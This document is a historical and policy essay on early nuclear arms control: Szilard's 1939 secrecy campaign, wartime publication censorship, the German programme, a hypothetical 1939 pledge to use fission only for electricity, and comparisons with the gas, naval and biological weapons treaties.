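Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he was refusing only because newspapers and journals were already explaining the energy that fission might release. According to Weart, his colleagues later recalled other reasons: he believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first and needed results to raise money for work on industrial nuclear power. The French also doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany and the Soviet Union. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind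 the plan. Jungk (1956), in *Heller als tausend Sonnen* (*Brighter than a Thousand Suns*), adds that Weisskopf's cable happened to arrive on 1 April. One of the French team told Jungk frankly that they had wanted publicity to get more money from their government.

A clear request in February, signed by Fermi or Bohr, might have overcome most of these objections. But in the same letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie also said that a pact, which he agreed with in principle, would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of taking up the question. Better diplomacy could not have answered this objection, because Szilard's plan deliberately left out the laboratories in Germany and the Soviet Union.

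### What silence in 1939 would have bought

*Nature* published the French estimate on 22 April. That month Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives. In Göttingen, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle described a reactor made of uranium and graphite in a lecture, which his colleague Georg Joos reported to the education ministry. On 29 April officials brought a small group of physicists to a secret meeting in Berlin. Weart believes the French paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He thinks Szilard's campaign very nearly succeeded, then failed disastrously.

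Szilard may have been very close to an agreement, but he was much further from keeping the possibility of a bomb secret, because Hahn's discovery was in print and at least three physicists had thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Physicists could still have hidden how many neutrons fission released. Weart says that only the Paris and New York groups were then trying to detect these neutrons, and that few laboratories had the skill and the radium to do so. But the measurement cost little, and any good physicist who read Hahn's paper could see why it mattered. Complete silence might have delayed the German and Soviet programmes by some months, perhaps a year.

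A delay of that length would hardly have affected the later arms race. The Soviet programme stalled in 1941, and its later growth depended on espionage and the bombing of Hiroshima. British and American physicists would have kept working, since Szilard's plan let them read each other's manuscripts. None of them would have accepted any limit on making a bomb. The plan was meant to keep Hitler from getting one first rather than to control arms.

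Silence in Germany would not have reassured physicists in America either, since they treated both openness and secrecy there as grounds for alarm. Josef Mattauch, one of the physicists at the Berlin meeting, ignored the order to keep quiet and told Siegfried Flügge, who worked with Hahn. Flügge thought it dangerous to hide such a discovery, so he published a detailed article on uranium chain reactions and then gave a newspaper interview. According to Jungk, physicists in America concluded that if the Nazis allowed this much to appear, they must know a great deal more. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie about reports that Germany was now suppressing papers on uranium, which he took as a reason for secrecy.

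### The secrecy of 1940

Once the war began, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the neutral United States continued, and Szilard tried to change that, starting with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. With Szilard's agreement, Einstein told the White House that it would be published unless somebody decided to withhold it.

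That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A good moderator must absorb almost none, and carbon turned out to be an excellent one. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy since 1939, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

In May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, though Turner apparently did not realise that it offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June, however, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

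To make the secrecy general, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then proposed that the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, review sensitive papers before journals printed them. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who passed them round a small committee and then told the editors its decision. The arrangement was voluntary, but within weeks it had stopped American physicists from publishing anything important about fission.

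Breit succeeded partly because his plan answered objections that had defeated Szilard's. A recognised scientific body backed him, and he promised that authors' papers would eventually be printed with the original dates and credit for their public spirit. The war helped him even more, because France was collapsing as he wrote to the editors. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was essentially at war.

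Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from their silence that they were secretly building a bomb, and he wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter was at most one of several reasons for reviving the Soviet work.

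### Whether secrecy held the Germans back

German physicists worked out without Turner's paper that a reactor would produce a new explosive material. Heisenberg's younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker realized this in 1940, as did Fritz Houtermans in Berlin by 1941.

The case that secrecy mattered is stronger for graphite. A measurement by Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, had made graphite look unusable to the Germans. Weart argues that Fermi and Anderson's figure, if published, could have shown the Germans that graphite was usable, and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

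Walker disputes this account in the 1990 article *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*. He found that Hanle had attributed Bothe's mistake to traces of boron and cadmium in the graphite, both of which absorb neutrons strongly. Hanle reported this to Army Ordnance, the weapons office in charge of the project, but its officials still chose heavy water because removing the impurities seemed too expensive. Heisenberg had also calculated that a graphite reactor would need much more uranium. A factory in occupied Norway already made heavy water, and the Germans ordered it to raise production from 20 litres a year to a metric ton. According to Walker, the story that Bothe's error ruined the project came from Heisenberg, who told it after the war, once he had read that the Americans had succeeded with graphite.

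The German army already knew about the error, so publishing the American figure would not have revealed it. Publication might still have changed the army's view of the cost, since Fermi and Anderson had got their low reading with graphite that Columbia had simply bought. But a reactor was only one step towards a bomb, and by early 1942 Army Ordnance had decided against industrial production because Germany needed its resources for weapons it could use sooner. Secrecy about graphite may have delayed a German reactor, but it probably did not determine whether Germany got a bomb.

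### Heisenberg's twelve people

Agreeing to leave the bomb unbuilt would have been closer to arms control than keeping fission secret, because physicists on every side would have accepted the same limit. The usual evidence that they could have agreed to this is a single sentence in Jungk's book. He reports, without giving a date or occasion, Heisenberg's remark that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented the building of atomic bombs through "gemeinsame Verabredungen" (agreements among themselves). Jungk himself adds that Heisenberg and Fermi, who met in Michigan that summer, were among the twelve and should have made a start.

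Heisenberg probably did say something of the kind. He read the whole book in November 1956 and sent Jungk a list of corrections, including one to the paragraph just before this sentence, and he did not object to the remark. But his correction undermines the claim, because he was supposed to help start the pact and did not yet think there was anything to agree about. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he says that he could not remember Fermi mentioning uranium, and that in 1939 he had not seriously considered that atomic weapons might play a part in the coming war.

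The number is also too low. By that summer, Anderson, Fermi, Szilard and Zinn in New York; Joliot-Curie, Halban, Kowarski and Perrin in Paris; and Hanle, Harteck, Groth and Joos in Germany had all worked on chain reactions or reported on them to officials. That is already twelve people, without Heisenberg or anyone in Britain or the Soviet Union. No one in 1939 could have known whom to include, either. Peierls and Turner both made essential discoveries in 1940, and neither would have been an obvious choice a year earlier.

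### Copenhagen and Farm Hall

Heisenberg said that he had raised the idea of a pact himself when he visited Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. They talked alone on a walk. In January 1957 Heisenberg told Jungk that he had begun by asking whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime. Bohr, startled, asked whether a bomb was really possible, and Heisenberg replied that it was, but only with a terrific technical effort. He then asked whether all physicists might agree not to attempt it, which Bohr thought hopeless. Heisenberg warned Jungk that his memory might be wrong. He also admitted that America had far better prospects of building a bomb than Germany, so his proposal had indirectly favoured Hitler.

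Bohr remembered the conversation differently. After reading Jungk's book, he drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them, and his family released them in 2002. In the drafts, he recalled Heisenberg saying that Germany would win the war and giving him the firm impression that German scientists were doing everything they could to develop atomic weapons. He remembered no hint that they were trying to prevent such weapons from being built.

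Historians have not settled the matter. David Cassidy, a biographer of Heisenberg, writes in Physics Today (2000) that he has found no wartime evidence that Heisenberg worried about the morality of fission research. He thinks Heisenberg wanted Bohr to use his influence to stop the Allies from building a bomb they could drop on Germany. Gottstein, a German physicist who defended Heisenberg in 2016, believes Bohr misunderstood Heisenberg's cautious approach. Even if Heisenberg's account is accurate, he was asking British and American physicists to trust colleagues in a country that had conquered most of Europe, without any way to check what those colleagues were doing.

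After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. Extracts in the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts* include their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Weizsäcker said that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn answered, "I don't believe that, but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men. He added that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb.

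These men had just learned that they had lost, and some were already deciding how to explain it. Weizsäcker himself admitted in the same conversation that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, so they could have been glad not to build one without ever having to refuse.

The wartime documents do not support the idea that German physicists refused to build a bomb. According to Walker, the German work was a weapons programme, and the scientists understood and accepted its aims. Army scientists, probably including the physicist Kurt Diebner, wrote a 150-page report that strongly recommended moving to industrial production, but the army turned them down. Walker accepts that some individuals may not have wanted a German bomb, but he finds no evidence that they deliberately held the project back. He also points out that it would have been odd to sabotage a bomb they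 thought could not be built before the war ended.

### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, quit work on the bomb when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt to build one. He had worked on it in Britain and then at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb and thought the threat of retaliation might stop Hitler from using it. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union but let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. He sailed for Britain that December.

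Rotblat's departure made no noticeable difference to the project, which tested a bomb seven months later. Because he had to keep his reasons to himself, he could not set an example for others. He later wrote that other scientists had also had doubts but stayed because they were curious, hoped to end the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. His decision to leave also depended on the news about Germany. In 1940 or 1942 he would not have joined a pact to leave the bomb unbuilt, and neither would most of the refugees who had pushed for secrecy.

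### How many people a pact needed

Joliot-Curie's condition, that a pact must include everyone able to do the work, applies most strictly to secrecy, because a single publication ends it. If each physicist independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 54 per cent for twelve physicists (0.95^12) and about 0.6 per cent for a hundred (0.95^100). But physicists watch one another, so the actual odds depend heavily on who publishes first. In March 1939 Fermi was willing to delay publication, but he changed his mind when he heard that the French had published.

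A refusal to build the bomb could survive a few defections, because no physicist could make one alone. It would fail once any government had enough willing people for a competent team, and the team did not have to be large. The Soviet Union restarted its programme in 1943 with about 20 scientists. *Mythos Atombombe*, a German study, puts the total membership of the German uranium project at fewer than 100.

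The number of people who could do the work also kept growing. In January 1939 they were a few dozen specialists, many of whom knew each other. By the end of that year anyone with good training in physics could learn the basic theory of fission from the journals, and officials in several countries were recruiting. Weizsäcker told Jungk after the war that it had not been enough for physicists to be a family. He said that perhaps they should have been an international order with disciplinary power over its members, though he doubted that modern science would allow one. Governments did have power over their physicists, through money, security rules and conscription, so after 1939 any lasting restraint would have needed the governments' consent.

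## A promise in 1939 to use fission only for electricity

If the major powers had promised in 1939 to use fission only to make electricity, their treaty would have given physicists the government backing that their own agreements lacked. No government seems to have proposed this before 1945. The earliest plans for international control that Zaidi and Dafoe describe date from 1944, when the Manhattan Project was already far advanced. Still, a 1939 pledge gives early arms control its best chance in one respect, because governments would have been giving up a weapon that none of them had and that most of their advisers did not believe in.

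### The clause and its signatories

As a treaty clause, the promise might have read:

> Each party shall use the fission of uranium or any other element only to generate electricity. No party shall make, test or use an explosive that draws its energy from fission.

Read literally, the first sentence would have outlawed most of what physicists were doing with fission. The experiments at Columbia produced no electricity, and the United States Navy wanted an engine for submarines. The drafters would have had to make an exception for research, which would have covered nearly everything British and American scientists did about the bomb until late 1941, including paper studies such as the Frisch-Peierls calculation and the MAUD report. Neither country would clearly have broken the promise until it set out to build a weapon.

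The League of Nations could not have brought the right governments together. Five powers worked on a bomb during the war, and only two of them, Britain and the Soviet Union, still belonged to the League in the spring of 1939. Germany and Japan had announced in 1933 that they were leaving, and the United States had never joined.

Diplomats negotiating a separate treaty would have had little time. The French estimate of neutrons per fission came on 22 April, just over four months before Germany invaded Poland. On 28 April, the day before German officials met secretly to discuss fission, Hitler renounced his naval agreement with Britain and his non-aggression pact with Poland. Roosevelt did not receive Einstein's letter until October, and any treaty he signed would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

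With more time, signatures might have been fairly easy to get. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris wanted to develop industrial power anyway, and British officials who thought a bomb impossible had little to lose by renouncing it. Hitler and Stalin might have signed too, because the clause provided for no inspectors and they could have worked on a bomb in secret. For the same reason, a government's signature would have been weak evidence of its intentions.

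### How close the permitted work comes to a bomb

Under the clause, a government could lawfully have mined uranium, built reactors of any size, enriched uranium for fuel and chemically processed the used fuel. It could also have built plants like Oak Ridge and Hanford and falsely described them as part of an electricity programme. Hanford's reactors generated no electricity, and power stations do not need uranium as highly enriched as Oak Ridge produced for the bomb, but foreign governments would have needed access to the plants to be sure the description was false.

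Enrichment for fuel and enrichment for weapons differ only in degree. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civilian nuclear plants, classes uranium enriched below 20 per cent as low-enriched and uranium at 20 per cent or above as high-enriched. It classes high-enriched uranium as "direct use material", which a bomb-maker could use without enriching it further. Weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched above 90 per cent, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The 20 per cent line is a convention, and a treaty that allowed enrichment for fuel would have needed a similar limit and a way to measure enrichment.

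Plutonium is harder to deal with, because a uranium reactor makes it whether or not the operator wants it. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry, estimates that a year's used fuel from a modern 1,000-megawatt reactor contains up to 290 kilograms of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, according to RECNA, an arms-control research centre at Nagasaki University, so one reactor could produce enough for up to about 48 such bombs a year. RECNA's more cautious figure of 8 kilograms per weapon reduces that to about 36, and WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, puts it at 25 to 30. The first reactors would have been much smaller, but by these figures even a much smaller reactor could make enough plutonium for a bomb each year.

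SIPRI considers plutonium from power stations usable even in a first-generation weapon, although weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239 and the plutonium in typical used fuel is only 50 to 60 per cent. The IAEA also counts the plutonium in used reactor fuel as direct use material. The World Nuclear Association objects that plutonium from power stations is "entirely unsuitable" for bombs because it contains too much of the isotope plutonium-240. Given the SIPRI and IAEA assessments, the industry's view is hard to accept as a basis for a treaty.

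A government that signed the clause would still have been free to choose reactors better suited to weapons. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, supplied electricity to the public from 1956, but the government had built it mainly to make plutonium for bombs. India later took plutonium for a nuclear explosion from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls* quotes American officials who considered a ban of this kind in 1946 and thought it would "stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions".

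### What the drafters could not have known

In 1939 the periodic table ended with uranium. Edwin McMillan's team at Berkeley discovered the next element, neptunium, in 1940, and the same team, by then under Glenn Seaborg, isolated plutonium early in 1941. In 1939, drafters could at best have named uranium-235 as a dangerous material. Banning its separation would have left plutonium, the cheaper route to a bomb, unrestricted. By Ord's account, the American uranium-235 process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and produced fewer bombs.

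The second sentence of the clause avoids this problem because it forbids a purpose, making an explosive, without listing any materials. It would have covered plutonium even before it was discovered. But inspectors cannot search for a purpose, so they need to know which material to count and how much missing material should cause concern.

Even with decades of experience, experts found it difficult to set numerical goals for nuclear inspections. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an IAEA advisory group spent several years on the task. The group, which submitted its estimates in 1977, had to decide what quantity of material was significant, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how many false alarms were acceptable. In 1939 physicists did not know even roughly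 how much uranium a bomb needed, so no inspector could have said what quantity was significant.

With hindsight, a better clause would have allowed reactors but forbidden anyone to separate plutonium from the used fuel. Nobody would have lost any electricity, because separation had no civilian use at the time. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) explains that the process came out of the wartime bomb project and that scientists found civilian applications for it later. A ban on separation would also have been easier to check than a ban on bombs, because any separation plant would have been a breach.

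Nobody had good grounds to propose such a promise until 1941, when Britain and Germany had been at war for over a year. Diplomats would also have needed to learn about plutonium from physicists who were keeping it secret. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner to hold back his paper in 1940 to keep a dangerous idea from Germany, but this secrecy would also have kept treaty drafters from learning what they needed to forbid.

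### When governments can control dual-use technology

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have agreed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, uses two features of a technology to explain why governments agree to limit some weapons but not others.

They call the first distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, where and how governments deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, governments need closer inspection to detect cheating.

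The second feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection more dangerous to the country that allows it. An inspector counting battleships at a shipyard may also learn about submarines and merchant ships, while an inspector at a specialised plant sees little beyond what they came to check. Combining the two features gives four kinds of case. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies but count 29 cases, because some technologies changed kind over time.

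| Military use | Role of the technology | Cases | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Specialised | 2 | Few technical obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | 16 | Many agreements, with restricted inspection or none, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Specialised | 6 | Some agreements, with narrow bans or close inspection, as with nuclear technology |
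| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | 5 | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Missiles are the best test, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets while their role stayed much the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

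Spy satellites and relations between the two countries had improved over the same years, so the technology was not the only cause. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that it matters, other things being equal. They also cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the new clarity to physical differences between the rockets, which is fair evidence that better satellites were not the only reason for it.

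Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need "relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme. But the technology is specialised, so inspectors at such plants learn little about a country's army or air force. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many governments accepted inspection under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. For countries without the bomb, the treaty resembles the imaginary clause of 1939 with inspectors added, since it forbids weapons but allows reactors and enrichment. An American official argued in 1967 that, without inspection, the treaty would be ineffective in many countries because intelligence services could often find a nuclear plant but could not usually tell what went on inside it.

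The comparison is less encouraging for 1939, when nobody had built a reactor and there was no separate nuclear industry to inspect. Physicists studied fission in university laboratories, ordinary chemical firms refined the uranium, and heavy water came from a factory in Norway. Inspectors would have needed access to German chemical works that also supplied the army, at a time when Germany was preparing for war. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets but also wanted to show Moscow that they were not building a bomb, whereas Hitler's government had no wish to reassure its neighbours.

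### The incentive to cheat

A toy example shows how little suspicion it takes to undermine a promise that nobody can check. Two governments have signed the pledge. Either can secretly build a bomb for 0.75 per cent of one year's output, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost the United States. If only one builds a bomb, the other loses 50 per cent of a year's output (an invented figure) through defeat or blackmail.

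Let p be the chance that the other government is cheating. A government that keeps its promise then has an expected loss of 50p, while one that builds a bomb loses 0.75 for certain. Building therefore has the smaller expected loss when p is above 0.015, or 1.5 per cent, so even a government that was 98 per cent sure that its rival was honest would build. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives it another reason to doubt the other's promise.

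The example makes the strong assumptions that the secret programme always succeeds in time, that a government with its own bomb loses nothing when the other has one too, that nobody punishes a cheat, and that being the only country with a bomb brings no advantage. Without the last assumption, the pledge would be weaker still. If a sole owner gained just 1 per cent of a year's output, a government would be better off building a bomb even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise.

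Other changes make the promise stronger. Suppose both governments expect that any bomb programme will end in an open race costing each of them another 10 per cent. Building then costs 10.75, and the threshold rises to 21.5 per cent. Early detection can raise it further, because a government that expects a warning can wait and build only if it has to. Let d be the chance of discovering the other side's programme in time to catch up. An honest government then expects to lose p × [50(1 − d) + 0.75d], and without the cost of a race the threshold is:

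| Chance of detecting a cheat in time | Suspicion at which building pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 99% | 60% |

Inspectors with an even chance of detecting a secret weapons programme barely help. They have to be very good before a moderately suspicious government can safely rely on them, and the warning has to come early. The Manhattan Project took almost three years from the start of heavy spending to the first test, so a government that discovered a rival's programme in its last year would probably have been too late.

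Doubt that a bomb is possible also makes the pledge easier to keep. If both governments put the chance at only one in ten, the expected loss from trusting the other side falls to a tenth, and the chance of cheating that each can accept rises to 15 per cent. Early in 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about one in ten. But Hitler occupied Prague that March, less than six months after promising at Munich that he wanted no more territory in Europe. Few British officials could have put the chance of his cheating below 15 per cent.

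As physicists grew more confident, the threshold would have fallen back towards 1.5 per cent. Governments also underestimated the cost, which would have lowered the threshold further, to about 0.3 per cent using Bush's late-1942 estimate of $400 million. The pledge would therefore have been most stable while officials thought a bomb unlikely, and least stable when they were deciding whether to build one.

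How much a government would lose if a rival cheated matters as much as how strongly it suspects cheating. If a rival's few hidden bombs would cost it only 1 per cent of a year's output, the threshold in the example is 75 per cent. In 1957 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, admitted that a government could hide enough material for twenty, forty or even fifty bombs from inspectors. Sokolski quotes him as saying that this would not have terrible consequences, because other countries' weapons would deter the cheat. Stassen could make this argument because the United States already had thousands of bombs. In 1939 no country had any, so nothing would have deterred the first country to cheat.

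### What the pledge might still have done

A defender of the pledge can accept all this and still argue that even a promise that eventually failed could have changed the arms race by setting a norm, delaying funding for bombs, or giving governments a place to talk.

Some later evidence supports the norm. Jet engines and microwave ovens date from the same decade as the atomic bomb and have spread around the world, while nuclear weapons have not. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build them as a hedge. International rules and pressure helped by making the weapons harder to build, although a country willing to accept the consequences could still build them. But powerful governments backed those rules, and nobody would have enforced a pledge in 1939. A promise that depended on conscience and public opinion would also have restrained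 Britain and the United States more than Germany or the Soviet Union, which would have made British and American leaders less willing to rely on it.

The American programme had very little money in its first three years, so to make a difference the pledge would have had to delay the 1941 decision to build a bomb. Even a year's delay might have mattered a great deal. If the war with Japan had still ended in 1945, Hiroshima would not have been bombed, and Stalin would not have had that proof that a bomb worked. But a treaty that approved nuclear electricity could have brought in money sooner. WISE points out that governments can use power programmes to justify building enrichment and reprocessing plants. Engineers trained on reactors for electricity could also have later worked on reactors for bombs.

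The best argument for the pledge is that it could have brought governments together before any of them had an arsenal to protect. When the United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The members of a commission founded in 1939 would have started as equals. They could have tightened the clause once they learned about plutonium, and Soviet officials would have had a regular place to ask what the Americans were doing.

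Such a commission would have had to survive the war, and its members would have had to discuss fission in front of governments they were about to fight. Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union might have formed a smaller one, but without Germany, which Szilard's secrecy plan also left out, it would not have removed the fear that led Britain and the United States to build the bomb. Its best chance of affecting the later race would have come in 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill were deciding whether to tell Stalin about the bomb. Keeping the bomb secret from him would have been harder if their governments had already promised him not to build one.

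## How comparable promises were kept or broken

Nobody tried the pledge of 1939, but governments made similar promises. In some they gave up a weapon before its value had been proven, and in others they accepted nuclear help on condition that they not use it to build bombs. The record of these promises is the best evidence on the third premise, that breaches could have been detected or would not have benefited the violator, and on the fourth, that an agreement would have survived war and political rupture.

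### Poison gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Their *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* provided for no inspectors or penalties. It applied only to wars among the parties and lapsed if a country outside it joined the fighting. Germany and France joined early, and Britain followed in August 1907, according to letters published by the Foreign Office (1907).

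Hardly anyone at the time thought of gas as a battlefield weapon. *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology* (Vec, 2017) found that lawyers writing before 1915 usually thought the wider Hague ban on poison applied to poisoning wells and food. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *gas warfare*, the German army tried chemical shells in October 1914 and January 1915 without effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops instead opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas.

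The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas, so its wording did not cover gas released from cylinders. Hansard (1915) records Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceding in the House of Commons that the declaration forbade only projectiles, although he thought the drafters had obviously meant to stop the gas however it was delivered. After the war, German lawyers argued that the ban also did not cover gas shells that scattered fragments, because these had more than one object.

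The loophole probably mattered less than the weak response to the breach. Vec finds that the only official protest came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, in February 1918. The French cared more about catching up with Germany than about arguing over the law, and Britain used gas within five months of Ypres. Each side called its own gas a reprisal. The declaration failed because the German army expected to gain from breaking it and its enemies preferred to copy the weapon. Detection was not the problem, since thousands of soldiers had witnessed the breach.

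Governments kept a later promise about gas better, though it involved no more checking than the earlier one. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925 they again renounced the use of gas, but Schmidt (2017) notes in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that they set up no system of verification or enforcement. Intelligence reports suggested that almost every signatory was developing offensive chemical weapons. When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all said they would respect the protocol, but none trusted the others to do so for long. Even so, none of them used gas on a large scale in battle. In July 1944 Churchill told his chiefs of staff that he might ask them to "drench Germany with poison gas", but his planners advised against it.

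Italy had also joined the protocol, but it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 against an army that had none. The contrast suggests that fear of retaliation restrained the great powers more than the protocol did. A nuclear pledge in 1939 would not have had that support, because no country yet had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

### Warships

The Five-Power Treaty, signed in Washington in February 1922, limited a weapon that its signatories already owned in large numbers. It capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, the battleships and other large warships that then decided sea power. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the caps were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the talks by proposing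 that the countries build no capital ships for ten years and scrap those under construction. According to an article in 1914-1918-online, he set the ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 that became the standard for the rest of the negotiations.

The treaty had no inspectors. The parties told one another the size of each replacement ship and when they began building it, and battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés knew well. Rivals would have had time to respond to cheating, and one extra battleship would not have won a war. The limits therefore met both halves of the third premise, and they held for over a decade. Japan then left openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

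Naval competition continued under the 1922 treaty, though on a smaller scale. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them until the three largest agreed on further limits in 1930.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, doubts that the treaty caused much of the restraint. He argues that arms control formally endorses decisions that governments have already made at home, and that the United States, Britain and Japan were all moving towards smaller fleets before they met. Since 1919 the British government had told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. But a government that wants to save money may still build if it fears that its rivals will. Hughes's ratio removed some of that fear, though the treaty could not restrain Japan once its leaders wanted a bigger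 fleet.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest match to the hypothetical 1939 clause, because it banned a weapon while allowing the science behind it. Its parties promised never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification. They could keep laboratories, vaccine plants and defensive research. The convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

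Soviet leaders helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine industry and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

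Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the convention gave Soviet officials no way to check. By Alibek's account, people inside the Soviet programme reasoned much like the suspicious governments in the toy example.

The convention also shows that a treaty can survive while a party breaks it. It remained in force throughout the Cold War, and formally it satisfies the fourth premise easily. The United States had given up little military advantage through Nixon's decision, since his advisers thought biological weapons unreliable in battle and the country had thousands of nuclear weapons. That arsenal also limited what the Soviet Union could gain from cheating.

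### Promises between allies about the bomb

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, while their countries were building the atomic bomb together, Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use it against each other, to use it against others only with each other's consent, and to tell nobody else about it unless both agreed. Churchill also let the president decide what industrial benefit Britain would get after the war. A joint committee in Washington supervised the work, and scientists from both countries worked side by side, so neither government needed inspectors.

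The two governments kept the clause about consent when the United States planned to use the bomb against Japan. On 4 July 1945 the British representative told the joint committee that his government agreed.

Roosevelt and Churchill's promise to keep collaborating in peacetime did not last. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, New York, they signed an aide-memoire agreeing that full collaboration on the bomb, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". It also rejected Bohr's proposal to approach the Soviet Union. Roosevelt told almost nobody about the agreement. After he died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy and had to ask the British for one. The American copy eventually turned up among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk had thought "Tube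 Alloys", the British code name for the bomb, had something to do with ships.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which placed nuclear work under a civilian commission and forbade its officials to share most of what they knew with any foreign country, including Britain. The Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it in that form had it known of the wartime agreements. The promise of collaboration between the two allies had lasted less than two years. One signatory had died, the other had lost an election, and the promise had no standing in American law.

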